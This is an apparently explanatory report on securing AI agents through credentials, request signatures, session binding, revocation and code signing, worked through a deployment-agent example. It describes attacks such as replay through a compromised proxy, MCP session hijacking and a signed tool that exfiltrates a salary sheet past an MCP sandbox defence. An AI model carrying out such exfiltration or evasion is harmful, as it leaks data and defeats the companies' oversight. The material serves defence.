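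Very short credential lifetimes leave little time to recover when the issuer fails. A thousand agents that renew every five minutes send the issuer more than three requests a second, which is manageable, but if the issuer goes down, every agent soon fails too. If the deployment agent's credential has five minutes left, the company has five minutes to restore the issuer. SPIFFE's book advises companies to rehearse failures of different lengths before relying on the system.

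### What a thief gains from a copy

Proof of possession reduces the value of a stolen credential in a different way, and the main methods differ in what the sender signs.

In mutual TLS, the agent signs a part of the opening exchange that includes fresh random values, so the signature is useless on any other connection. The certificate is not secret, and a thief gains nothing by copying it. SPIFFE's book puts the delay from setting up a TLS connection at about 12 to 17 milliseconds, with very little overhead after that.

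DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) adds a similar check to OAuth. The authorization server ties each access token to the agent's public key. With every request, the agent sends the token and a signed proof. The proof contains the request's method (such as GET or POST), its address without query parameters, the time, a unique number and a digest of the token. NIST recommends DPoP to prevent many forms of token theft. The proof does not cover the body of the request, where the agent would name the version to release.

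The IETF's WIMSE group has defined two kinds of credential that tie a workload's name to its public key. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) explains that a certificate is used for connections such as mutual TLS, and a Workload Identity Token is used for individual messages. An agent that uses the identity token must also use either a proof token or an HTTP message signature to prove that it holds the private key.

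A proof token is a short signed statement that accompanies a message. IETF's *WIMSE Workload-Proof-Token* (2026) requires it to expire within minutes or seconds and to contain a number that is almost certain to be unique, such as 128 random bits. The proof token also contains a digest of the identity token, so an attacker cannot attach the proof to a different identity token. *Workload Proof Token (WPT)* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2025) shows a version that also includes a digest of a session token. An example in the August 2026 version of the IETF draft contains the address the agent made the proof for, but not the request's method or a digest of its body.

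HTTP message signatures cover more of the request than proof tokens do. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) describes how workloads can use them with WIMSE credentials. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the agent must sign the HTTP method, the path and query, a digest of the body, and the identity token. The service can also sign its response. However, agents can use proof tokens outside HTTP too, for example with queued messages.

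| Method | What a thief might copy | What the copy allows |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The key | Everything the key permits, until someone cancels it |
| Bearer token | The token | Everything the token permits, until it expires |
| Mutual TLS | The certificate | Nothing without the private key |
| DPoP | The token and one proof | A request with the same method and address, but possibly a different body, while the proof is valid |
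| WIMSE proof token | The identity token and one proof | A request to the same address, but possibly with a different method or body, while the proof is valid |
| HTTP message signature | One signed request | The same request again, while the signature is valid |

For the last three methods, the service can reject a second use of a request by keeping a record of the unique number in each one. A thief who intercepts a request before it arrives can still use it once, because the service has not yet seen the number.

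SPIFFE also supports a bearer token, the JWT-SVID, which anyone who steals it can use until it expires. Vega advises using certificates whenever possible and these tokens only when a proxy stands between the two workloads. The tokens can also replace worse credentials. For example, Amazon's cloud accepts them from workloads running elsewhere in place of long-lived access keys.

### Checking one signed request

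Suppose that at 14:03:00 the deployment agent asks the production gateway to release version 4.2 of the company's online shop. The example below puts fields from WIMSE proof tokens and HTTP message signatures under one signature.

| Field | Value | What the gateway checks |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Identity token for `spiffe://example.org/agents/deploy`, valid until 14:10:00 | The company's issuer signed it and it has not expired |
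| Audience | `https://gateway.example.org` | This is the gateway's own address |
| Expiry | 14:04:00 | This time has not passed |
| Unique number | 128 random bits | The gateway has not seen it before |
| Method | `POST` | The request arrived with this method |
| Path | `/releases` | The request arrived at this path |
| Body digest | SHA-256 digest of `{"app":"shop","version":"4.2"}` | The body that arrived has the same digest |
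| Signature | Made with the agent's private key over all the fields above | The public key in the credential confirms it |

The gateway starts with the credential because it contains the public key needed to check the signature. It then rebuilds the signed text from the method and path of the request it received. If the signature matches, someone with the agent's private key signed exactly these values, and the gateway can check the rest. The gateway must also have its own list of fields that every signature must cover. Otherwise it might accept a valid signature that covers only the path.

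Suppose an attacker has taken over a proxy between the agent and the gateway. The attacker changes the version in the request body from 4.2 to 3.9, an old release with a known flaw. The signature is still valid because the digest in the request has not changed, but that digest no longer matches the one the gateway computes from the body, so the gateway rejects the request. If the attacker replaces the digest as well, the signature check fails.

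The attacker might instead send the unchanged request to another gateway, `https://gateway-eu.example.org`, which controls the company's European servers. This gateway trusts the same issuer, so the credential and signature are valid there. The method, path and body also match. Only the audience is wrong, so the European gateway must check it against its own address.

The attacker could also resend the original request to the original gateway at 14:03:20. Every field is correct, but the gateway has already recorded the unique number and refuses the repeat. After 14:04:00, the gateway would reject the request as expired, so it can delete the number. At 50 requests a second, it would need to store about 3,000 numbers at a time, plus a few more to allow for differences between clocks. If the gateway runs on several servers, they have to share this record, or the attacker could use the request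 once on each server.

Leaving out a field removes one of these protections:

- **Body digest:** The attacker can choose a different version to release.
- **Audience:** Any gateway that trusts the issuer may accept the request.
- **Method:** The attacker can change `POST` to `DELETE`, which might remove releases instead of adding one. Kasselman and colleagues warn that signing the path and query does not protect the method or the host's address.
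- **Unique number:** The attacker can repeat the request as often as the gateway allows until 14:04:00.
- **Expiry:** The gateway has to remember every unique number until the credential expires.
- **Credential:** If the agent has two credentials for the same key, the attacker can swap one for the other, perhaps gaining wider permissions.

The agent also has to sign anything else that affects what the gateway does. For example, if a separate header marks a release as a trial run and the agent doesn't sign it, an attacker could remove the header and turn the trial into a real release.

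### Proxies, relayed messages and stolen private keys

Mutual TLS identifies the software at the other end of the connection, which may not be the agent. Companies often put a proxy in front of a service to distribute traffic or inspect requests. The proxy ends the agent's TLS connection and opens a new one to the gateway, so the gateway receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. SPIFFE's book describes the same problem where a bridge connects older systems to newer ones. The service can verify the bridge's identity, but not which workload is on the other side.

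The proxy can add the agent's name to the request, but the gateway then has to trust the proxy to check the agent correctly and remove any false names that outsiders supply. A signature on the message avoids this because it stays valid through any number of proxies, as long as they leave the signed parts unchanged. A proxy that rewrites addresses can therefore make the signature invalid if it changes a signed part.

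Because the signature is independent of the connection, an attacker can take a signed message from one connection and deliver it over another, and the signature will still be valid. Suppose a compromised proxy holds back the deployment agent's request at 14:03:00 and delivers it at 14:03:50. The gateway accepts the request because it has never seen the unique number and the request has not expired. If the company cancelled the release at 14:03:30, the release goes ahead anyway. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but makes the gateway more likely to reject genuine requests on a slow network. Tying the signature to one connection, known as channel binding, would stop the attacker from moving it to another.

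None of these methods can distinguish the agent from a thief who has its private key. Vega accepts this risk and limits it with short-lived certificates, since a stolen key becomes useless when its certificate expires. A stolen key for the deployment agent would work for at most ten minutes.

Kasselman and colleagues also recommend, but do not require, keeping private keys in a TPM or similar hardware where possible. An intruder who controls the agent's machine can still use the chip to sign requests. SPIRE's usual method gives less protection because the helper passes the private key to the agent's program, and an intruder may be able to read it from the program's memory.

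### Post-quantum signatures

Vega's assessment specifies elliptic-curve keys, and the example proof token in the IETF draft uses an elliptic-curve signature. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could derive the private key from the public key, which is in every certificate and identity token. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that in early December US officials urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography after unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

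For agents, the most urgent keys to replace are those that last longest. To forge the deployment agent's signature, an attacker has to break its key within ten minutes, before the certificate expires. The issuer's signing key is a better target because it lasts longer and an attacker who breaks it can create credentials for every agent in the company. Factory-installed keys in security chips may be the slowest to change, since many existing chips cannot use the new algorithms and the company would have to replace them.

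Once the issuer and the receiving services support a new algorithm, replacing the agents' own keys should be comparatively easy. SPIRE already gives each agent a new key at every renewal, so the company could change the type of key without visiting each machine. Static API keys contain no signature to upgrade, but an attacker who records encrypted traffic now may be able to decrypt it years later and use any API key in it that nobody has replaced. A ten-minute token in the same traffic would have expired long before.

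The new signatures are also much larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard from NIST, has 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte public keys, compared with 64 and 32 bytes for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve method. With each request, an agent using WIMSE would send a public key, the issuer's signature and its own signature. Converted to text, these would take up more than 8,000 characters, which exceeds the default limit on request headers in some web servers. Mutual TLS has an advantage here because the agent sends its certificate and signature only once per connection.

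## Tying a request to one live session

Several runs of the deployment agent can share one name, so the gateway cannot determine from a valid signature which run sent a request or whether the company has since stopped that run.

### Session numbers, credentials, connections and tasks

Suppose the company starts session 4127 at 14:00 to release version 4.2 of its online shop. The agent gets a ten-minute credential and opens a TLS connection to the gateway. An agent's session can outlast several credentials and connections, and one connection can carry requests for several tasks. People often treat the session, credential, connection and task as one thing because in a short script they begin and end almost together.

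| | In the example | When it ends | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session number | 4127 | When the company closes the session | Who is using the number |
| Credential lifetime | 14:00 to 14:10 | At a fixed time, whatever the agent is doing | Which run is using the credential |
| Network connection | TLS from the agent's host to the gateway | When either side closes it or the network fails | Which task a message belongs to |
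| Task | Release version 4.2 | When the release finishes or someone cancels it | Who is asking |

In Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol agents use to give each other work, each piece of work has a task ID, and related tasks share a context ID. According to MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each broker (an agent that passes work on to others) creates its own pair of IDs for the requests it receives. The last agent in a chain therefore has different IDs from the first, and someone has to keep a record that connects them.

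The Model Context Protocol (MCP) used to have sessions, but applications started them at different points. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, most desktop programs started one at launch, and web applications typically started one per page load. A tool server could not determine whether a session corresponded to a conversation, a user or a single request. The July revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed sessions. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, now creates a handle like `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes it in later calls.

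### Why knowing the number proves nothing

A server uses a session number to find the right stored data, much as a bank uses an account number to find an account. Anyone who has seen the number can repeat it. Session numbers appear in logs, and Alexander expects handles to spread further, into chat histories and the instructions that agents write for subagents.

Servers "MUST NOT use sessions for authentication" under the security guidance for the earlier Model Context Protocol (2025). The protocol's current *Security Best Practices* applies the same rule to handles. A server that uses authorization must verify every request, and it should store each handle with the user ID from the verified token so it can refuse the handle from anyone else. A server without authentication can check only the handle, so its handles are bearer tokens. Alexander recommends giving them at least 128 random bits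 and a limited lifetime.

Checking the user is not enough for the deployment agent, because every run has the same name. Session 4128 could present session 4127's handle and pass the check. To prevent this, the gateway needs something that differs between runs, such as a separate key for each session or the instance identifier that McGuinness proposes.

MCP requests also have an ID, but its only purpose is to match a reply to its request. Under Alexander's rules, a sender may reuse an ID once the reply has arrived, so the ID doesn't protect against replay.

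### Session hijacking in MCP and Agent2Agent

Few developers of MCP servers handle session IDs themselves. Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, and 90% did not use the session ID in their own code. Most relied on a shared library (SDK) to manage sessions, so one missing check in a library could affect many servers.

The simplest mistake is using a predictable session ID. JFrog's *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025) describes an MCP library that used a memory address as the session ID. Such addresses are neither unique nor random, so an attacker could guess a future ID and have the server send false replies to another client. MCP's guidance is to generate IDs with a secure random number generator.

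Random session IDs do not help if an attacker finds one in a log. In March 2026, GitHub's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) reported that MCP's Ruby library did not check who was opening a session's stream of replies, so someone else with the ID could receive the replies while the real user got nothing. Version 0.9.2 fixed the flaw. At the time, only two of the ten official MCP libraries, C# and Go, tied sessions to users.

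GitHub contrasted the Ruby library with the Python one, which refused a second stream for the same session. But in July, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) reported that the Python library looked up sessions by ID alone. The library checked that the sender had a valid token but not that the sender had created the session, so one authenticated client could send messages in another's session. Since version 1.27.2, the library has recorded who created each session and replied "not found" to everyone else, just as it does when a session does not exist. OSV warns that where many users share one OAuth client, the token must also identify the individual user, or the library will still treat them all as the same user.

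The same release fixed a related flaw in an experimental feature for long-running tasks. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026), the library did not record which session had created a task, so any connected client could list, read or cancel other clients' tasks. The fix restricts each session to its own tasks. However, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-52870*, if the developer chose a task's ID, any session that has the ID can still reach the task.

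The evidence for A2A is thinner. One contributor, amit-raut, reported in *SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* that version 0.3.25 of the A2A Python library accepted a context ID without checking who owned it, which could let one user add messages to another's conversation. The project had not merged the proposed repair by May 2026. The protocol itself is stricter. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that A2A 1.0 requires an authorization check on every operation, including reading and cancelling tasks. The server must make this check before any lookup that might reveal whether the task exists.

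The current version of MCP has no sessions, but servers that still use them need these repairs. GitHub (2026) notes that the main libraries remain compatible with older versions, so session IDs will be in use for some time.

### Challenges, one-time numbers and channel binding

Ownership checks stop other users, but they don't show that a request is new or that it arrived over the agent's own connection. Three further methods check for these properties.

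When an agent signs a fresh random challenge from the gateway, the signature proves that the agent has the key and that it signed after the gateway issued the challenge. A number chosen by the agent is weaker evidence of when it signed, because an intruder who briefly controls the agent could sign many requests with future dates and use them after losing access. However, a challenge requires an extra exchange of messages before the request.

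A **one-time request number**, like the one in the signed request for version 4.2, lets the gateway reject repeated requests, but the gateway has to record the number before it acts. If it starts the release first and crashes before recording the number, an attacker can resend the request and cause a second release. A challenge can also serve as the one-time number if the gateway accepts each challenge only once.

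**Channel binding** ties a signature to one connection. It uses a TLS function called an exporter, which lets the two ends, and nobody else, compute the same secret value from their connection's keys. Each connection gives a different value. If the agent signs a digest of this value, the gateway can compare that digest with one computed from its own copy. A signature that an attacker has moved from another connection will not match.

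### The channel-bound acceptance draft

*A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) combines all three methods. It is an Internet-Draft from July 2026, submitted by an individual for information only, and is not an IETF standard. It expires on 31 January 2027.

Okutomi discusses a failure called context diversion, in which every credential is valid but belongs to another service, task or target. For example, the deployment agent might hold a valid permission for the test environment, and a production gateway that checks only the signature might accept it.

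The draft separates two pieces of evidence that a gateway could easily confuse:

- An **authority grant** is a statement from an authority that the gateway trusts. It identifies the agent's key and authorizes an agent, task and target. It does not prove that the agent is at the other end of this connection.
- A **session proof** is a statement that the agent signs with that key. It proves that the key's holder has tied this grant to this connection. It does not authorize anything.

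The gateway needs both a grant and a session proof, and it must check them against its own records. A copied grant can't be used without the private key, and a valid session proof doesn't extend access beyond the test environment if that is all the grant covers.

The draft leaves message formats to other specifications. For the deployment agent, the exchange could work as follows.

1. The company's authorization server signs a grant that allows the agent's key to release version 4.2 through the production gateway until 14:10.
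2. The agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the gateway and sends the grant. The gateway checks it and computes a digest of the exact bytes it received.
3. The gateway sends a random challenge of at least 128 bits.
4. Both sides build the same text, called the context. It contains the grant's digest, the gateway's address, the task, the target, the challenge and a few fields that describe the type of exchange. The length of each field comes before its content, so two different sets of fields cannot produce the same text.
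5. Both sides compute *E* = TLS-Exporter(connection, label, context, 32 bytes). The label is a fixed string that the agent may not choose.
6. The agent signs a session proof containing digests of *E*, of the context and of the public key it used for the TLS connection.
7. The gateway computes the three digests itself and compares them with the agent's. It then checks the task and target against its own records, stores the one-time values, and only then passes the request on.

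Changing any part of the context changes *E*, so if an attacker substitutes another task, the comparison in step 7 fails even though the signature is genuine.

Step 7 also requires the gateway to know what it expects before it reads the request. Under the draft, a task name from the agent's message is only an observation, and the gateway may not use it as the expected value when checking the request. For a one-off action such as a release, the gateway should refuse the request if it cannot reach its record of used challenges.

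Okutomi compares this with another proposal, which ties an OAuth token to one mutual TLS connection and lets the agent use a single proof for every request over that connection. This saves work but does not by itself tie the token to a task or target.

Channel binding protects against the compromised proxy that held back a request and delivered it later over its own connection. That connection has a different exporter value, so the gateway rejects the proof. The gateway also rejects an honest proxy for the same reason. A company whose load balancer ends TLS connections therefore cannot use the draft's direct method, and the draft lists requirements for proxies without defining a complete method for them. Many companies will find this the main obstacle. Separate implementations of the draft would also be incompatible until somebody specifies the formats.

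Like the other proof-of-possession methods, the draft does not protect against a thief who has both the private key and the grant.

### Resumed, moved, divided and finished sessions

Suppose the agent's connection fails at 14:04 and it reconnects a minute later. TLS can resume an earlier connection with a shorter opening exchange, but Okutomi counts the result as a new connection that needs a new challenge and proof. The gateway must also ignore identity claims in data that the agent sends before the opening exchange is complete, because attackers can replay that data. The new proof shows only that a holder of the key has connected, which could be another run with the same key instead of session 4127. A token for continuing the session is not enough by itself to rule this out. Another mechanism has to authenticate the session's saved state and tie it to the new connection, and the draft leaves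 that mechanism to later specifications.

Moving the session to another host raises the same problem and, at least under McGuinness's rules, also involves a new key. The old grant identifies the old key, so the agent needs a new grant before it can do anything at the gateway. This helps because the authorization server can cancel the old grant when it issues the new one. If the platform instead copies the old key to the new host, only the company's own record of where session 4127 is running can show that one of the two hosts should have stopped.

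The session might also divide its work between two subagents, one to test version 4.2 and one to release it. Alexander gives a similar example in which several subagents add products to one shopping basket but each needs its own browser. Handles suit this because the first agent can share the basket's handle while each subagent creates its own browser. But sharing a handle gives a subagent no authority. Under Okutomi's rules, each subagent needs a grant that identifies the subagent's own key and allows no more than the parent's grant. Knowing the parent's task number is not evidence of delegation. If both subagents send requests over one connection, each task still needs its own context and challenge.

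A parent that creates a subagent's key may keep a copy and later act as the subagent. A session proof cannot reveal this. If the gateway needs to rule it out, Okutomi requires evidence that the parent has no access to the key, such as a signed hardware report.

A request that arrives after its task has ended is the hardest case for these methods. Suppose an engineer cancels the release at 14:03:30, and the agent, which has not received the cancellation, requests the release at 14:03:50. The grant is valid until 14:10, the connection is open, the challenge is fresh and the signature is correct. The gateway can refuse only if it looks up the task's current state, which it should do immediately before acting. Okutomi notes that ending a session or task number does not revoke the grant or the key, and revoking the grant does not close the task. The company has to connect these operations itself.

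### Short expiry and active cancellation

A company can end a session's access by waiting for its credential to expire or by telling the gateway to stop accepting it. Expiry needs no message, so it works even when the network between the issuer and the gateway is down. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), written by a group that studies threats to agent identity, recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes. Members of the group had found production tokens that lasted four months. The response also warns that an agent may keep a working refresh token after finishing its task, in which case short-lived access tokens achieve little.

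Active cancellation is faster but depends on the gateway getting the news. There are three common ways:

- The gateway can regularly download a **revocation list** of cancelled credentials.
- It can use **introspection**, which means asking the issuer whether a token is still valid.
- The issuer can send the gateway a message when something changes. The OpenID Foundation suggests its **Shared Signals Framework**, a standard way for systems to send each other security events in real time.

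With shared signals, the company's identity system could notify every gateway that session 4127 is no longer trusted, for example because of a stolen key, an engineer's decision or a failed check of the agent's software. The message has to identify the session in a way that each gateway can match to its own connections and tokens. If it contains only the agent's SPIFFE name, a gateway must either stop every run of the deployment agent or ignore the message. The OpenID Foundation wants companies to be able to cut off one agent without affecting its user's account or other agents.

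The time for which a cancelled session can still act is easy to calculate. Let *L* be the credential's lifetime, *a* its age when the company cancels the session, and *r* the time until the gateway learns of the cancellation. The session can act for whichever is shorter:

min(*L* − *a*, *r*).

Suppose the company cancels session 4127 at 14:03:30, when the credential is 3.5 minutes old and has 6.5 minutes left. A compromised agent sends the gateway one request every five seconds.

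| How the gateway learns | Longest time the session can still act | Most requests it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 6 minutes 30 seconds | 78 |
| Revocation list, downloaded every 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 12 |
| Introspection, with each answer reused for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 6 |
| Shared signal that takes 2 seconds to arrive | 2 seconds | 1 |
| Introspection for every request | None | 0 |

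The first row assumes that the issuer refuses to renew the credential. If nobody tells the issuer about the cancellation, the agent gets a new credential at 14:05 and keeps working. The table also leaves out the time before anyone notices a problem, which may be much longer than any delay it lists.

Introspection for every request gives the best result here, but it delays each request, and the gateway has to refuse them all when the issuer is down. A shared signal avoids both problems. If the signal is lost, though, the gateway may not detect the loss, and the session can act for the full six and a half minutes. With a four-month token, one lost signal could leave the session active for months. For the deployment agent, it is sensible to combine signals with ten-minute credentials and use introspection only for releases.

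Cancelling a session does not stop work that the gateway has already started. If the gateway began copying version 4.2 to the company's servers at 14:03:29, the copying continues unless the gateway also cancels that job. A connection can also stay open for hours after a ten-minute certificate has expired, because in mutual TLS a server normally checks the client's certificate only during the opening exchange. The gateway should close each connection when the certificate expires or the company cancels the session, whichever comes first.

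## Signed and unsigned software: what a signature on a runtime shows

A live session can hold a valid credential even if the company has not approved the software running it. Code signing lets the company recognise approved software, and a launch check stops any other software from starting.

### The parts of an agent that a company can sign

A company can sign any part of an agent that it holds as a file, but publishers sign some parts much more often than others.

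| Part | Do publishers commonly sign it? | What the signature leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Yes, more than most other parts | Anything the program fetches after it starts |
| Agent program and its libraries | Often, in public package registries | Whether an intruder interfered with the build |
| Tools and skills | Only some publishers | Code on the tool provider's own servers |
| Model weights | Only some publishers | A model that another company hosts |
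| System prompt and configuration | Seldom | Text the agent reads during its task |

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* still listed a signing protocol for skills as future work. NVIDIA now signs its own skills, as its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains.

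Model files need signatures partly because some formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, including one that gave an attacker a remote command line. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

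Signatures are least useful for software that runs elsewhere. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes certificates that list a digest for each of an agent's tools. For a closed-source tool, the digest covers only the public description of its name, version and interface, so the provider can replace the code without changing the digest.

### How signing works, from digest to launch

A skill or model usually has many files, so the signer computes a digest of each one, lists the digests and signs the list. OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, works this way. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the format's software in April 2025.

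NVIDIA uses the same format for skills. A strict check fails if the folder contains a file that the signature does not cover, but users can tell the software to ignore such files. That option is risky for an agent, because an extra text file can change its behaviour as much as an extra program. Users following the guide download the certificate for checking signatures from NVIDIA's `skills` repository on GitHub. An intruder who took over that repository could replace a skill, its signature and the certificate together, so a company should keep its own copy of the certificate.

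Signing traditionally requires a long-lived private key, which a thief could use for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, uses short-lived keys instead. The signer, either a person or an automated build system, logs in through an identity provider. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the signer's identity to a new key, and the signer discards the key after use. Anyone who checks the signature specifies which identity and provider to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows this check for models.

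Sigstore also records the signature in Rekor, a public log described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The log combines the digests of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest represents the whole log. Altering an old entry changes that final digest, so outside observers who kept the earlier digest can detect the change. Proving that a log of a billion entries contains a particular one takes only about 30 digests. The recorded time shows that the certificate was still valid when the signer used it. A thief with access to the company's build system can still sign, but the company can watch the log for signatures it did not make.

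The build system can attach a signed record, called build provenance, of how it made the software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for these records, which identify the build system, the source code and the settings. SLSA (2026) requires a hosted build system and authenticated provenance for Build Level 2. Level 3 also requires the system to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing keys.

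Signatures and related records don't stop bad software unless something checks them before launch. In Kubernetes, an admission controller examines each request to start a container and can refuse it. The controller should also refuse when a record is missing or it cannot complete a check. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies the same rule to skills and limits the access that each approved signer's skills may have. The agent's runtime locks the list of signers before it reads any outside text, so a hostile document cannot cause the agent to add a signer.

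### Digest checks in NemoClaw

NemoClaw is NVIDIA's open-source system for running the OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. A package called a blueprint defines the sandbox, its policies and its model settings. In the launch order given in NVIDIA's *Architecture*, NemoClaw finds the blueprint, checks that its version is compatible, and compares its digest with the expected value before planning and creating the sandbox. If the digests differ, the launch fails before NemoClaw creates anything, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Runtime Uses Digest-Verified Blueprints for Tamper-Proof Agent Configurations?* (2026).

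The blueprint identifies the container image by its digest, so checking the blueprint also confirms which image will run. NVIDIA's *How can I guarantee the container image running my AI agent* (2026) calls silent replacement of the image "impossible". That is fair if the attacker controls only the image registry, but someone who can change both the blueprint and its expected digest can still replace the image.

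NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* describes two further gaps. The digest requirement does not apply to images that users build themselves. The standard image also contains a digest of OpenClaw's configuration file, but by default the agent's own account can change both the file and the digest. NemoClaw therefore starts even if the two do not match, unless an administrator has made the stored digest read-only and assigned it to the root account.

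### The deployment agent at launch

For the deployment agent, the company's build team could publish a signed release record like this one, with the digests shortened:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number | 27 |
| Valid until | 09:00 tomorrow |
| Image | `sha256:9c41…e07b` |
| System prompt | `sha256:5d20…a913` |
| Expected source | The `deploy-agent` repository |
| Expected builder | The company's build system |

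The admission controller checks the record's signature and expiry, compares the image's digest with the record, and confirms that the build provenance gives the expected source and builder. It does not read the system prompt, which is in a separate file, so the image contains a small starter program that checks the prompt before starting the agent. Removing the starter would change the image's digest.

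Suppose an engineer in a hurry adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to skip any test that takes longer than five minutes. The image and all its signatures pass. The starter then computes the prompt's digest and compares it with the record:

```
approved  sha256:5d20…a913
found     sha256:b87f…4c66
```

The values differ, so the starter exits. The agent never runs and never requests a credential from SPIRE. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would have had the same result, because the comparison does not measure how important a change is. Before the engineer can use the new prompt, someone must approve it and the build team must publish record 28.

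*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* extends this comparison to an agent's skills while it runs. If *S*(*t*) is the list of skills at time *t*, the agent keeps its access only while

SHA-256(canonical(*S*(*t*))) = *H*,

where *H* is the digest in the agent's certificate and "canonical" means that the list always has the same order and format. The paper leaves memories and preferences out of the digest so that an agent can learn without losing access. A hostile instruction in its memory will therefore also pass.

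### Four hard cases

The production launch check should refuse a developer's unsigned prototype, even if it is harmless. If the company required signatures on every laptop, developers would probably sign everything automatically, and a signature would no longer show that someone had reviewed the build. The company can instead let unsigned builds run in a test environment, under names that the production gateway does not accept.

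An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. If version 2.3 of the deployment agent had a serious flaw, an attacker who can choose which version starts would choose that one, which is called a rollback attack. The Update Framework (TUF) counters this with signed metadata that identifies the current release. Each new metadata record has a higher number than the last and an expiry date. The launch check refuses expired records and any record with a lower number than the last one it accepted. An attacker who blocks updates can keep a machine on an old record only until it expires, which takes at most a day if the build team issues records daily. The company can still return to an older version by issuing a new record with that version's digest.

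Unsigned data can also control what a signed program does. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025) describes how attackers exploited this in ScreenConnect, a remote-control program. Its installer stored the controlling server's address in a part of the file that the signature did not cover, so the attackers could change the address to their own server and Windows still accepted the signature. An agent that downloads its system prompt at startup has the same weakness unless the program checks a digest or signature on the download. Such checks don't work for bug reports and web pages, which the agent has to read but nobody can approve in advance.

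An image registry lets a publisher move a version label such as `latest` to new content, so approving "the latest image" approves whatever the label points to next. Labels that look permanent can move too. Gridinsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware* reports that attackers pointed the labels of Laravel-Lang packages to code that stole credentials.

JFrog's *Integrity Violation Explainability* describes a product that compares the digest of each running image with the one now stored under the same label. The product rates a mismatch as critical for a label like `v1.0.0` but medium for `latest`, where the usual cause is a new build that the company has not yet deployed. For the deployment agent, the release record avoids the problem because it contains a digest instead of a label.

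### A valid signature on a harmful tool

The main objection to signing is that a signature shows who published software, not whether the software is safe. NVIDIA says this in its guide to signed skills. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem using a signed tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool worked, but it also kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and hid it in a later request to the text-reading service, which had permission to see invoices but not salaries.

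The researchers ran this attack against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and network addresses a tool can use. Its strongest configuration blocked every attempt to send data directly to an unlisted server. The hidden transfer succeeded in all three trials under each of seven configurations, because it went to an address the tool was allowed to contact. Across 91 generated variants, a list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that contacted an attacker's server and none of the 20 that used a permitted address.

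Aun and colleagues propose running each call in temporary copies of the tool, each containing only data that its destination may see. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs, while the other arrangements they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Their method does not prevent harmful commands to a permitted destination, which are the greater danger with an agent that releases code.

Defenders of signing reply that signatures still provide attribution and recall. A signature shows whose key or account approved a harmful tool, so the company knows whom to contact and which other software to examine. The company can also withdraw approval for that exact version and search its launch records for every machine that ran it. Withdrawal prevents new launches, but the company must separately cancel sessions already running.

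If publishers review software before signing it, the signature also lets users confirm that their installed copy is the one the publishers reviewed. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes this process for skills, which publishers scan for risky behaviour and test by running agents with and without them before signing.

A signature does not show who controls a program when the publisher signs copies for strangers. Unmitigated Risk reports that anyone with an email address could get a signed installer from Atera, another maker of remote-control software, through a free trial. The signature identified Atera, not the anonymous customer in control. Malicious copies of ScreenConnect were hard to recall because attackers could keep making variants with different digests and the same valid signature, and blocking the certificate would also have blocked legitimate copies. A launch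 check that accepts only listed digests would reject these variants, but somebody has to approve every new version.

### Harmful tools and skills in 2025 and 2026

Whether signing would have stopped an attack depends heavily on which signatures the check accepts. If it accepts any valid signature, an attacker can easily pass it by signing the harmful software with a new key. A check that accepts only approved signers is much stronger.

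| Case | Would accepting any valid signature have stopped it? | Would accepting only approved signers have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful skills on ClawHub, 2026 | No | Yes, unless the company had approved the attacker |
| "DeepSeek-Claw" skill, 2026 | No | Yes, if every installation went through the check |
| TanStack packages, May 2026 | No | No |
| Altered ScreenConnect installers, 2025 | No | No, if the company had approved the vendor |
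| Atera trial installers, 2025 | No | No, if the company had approved the vendor |

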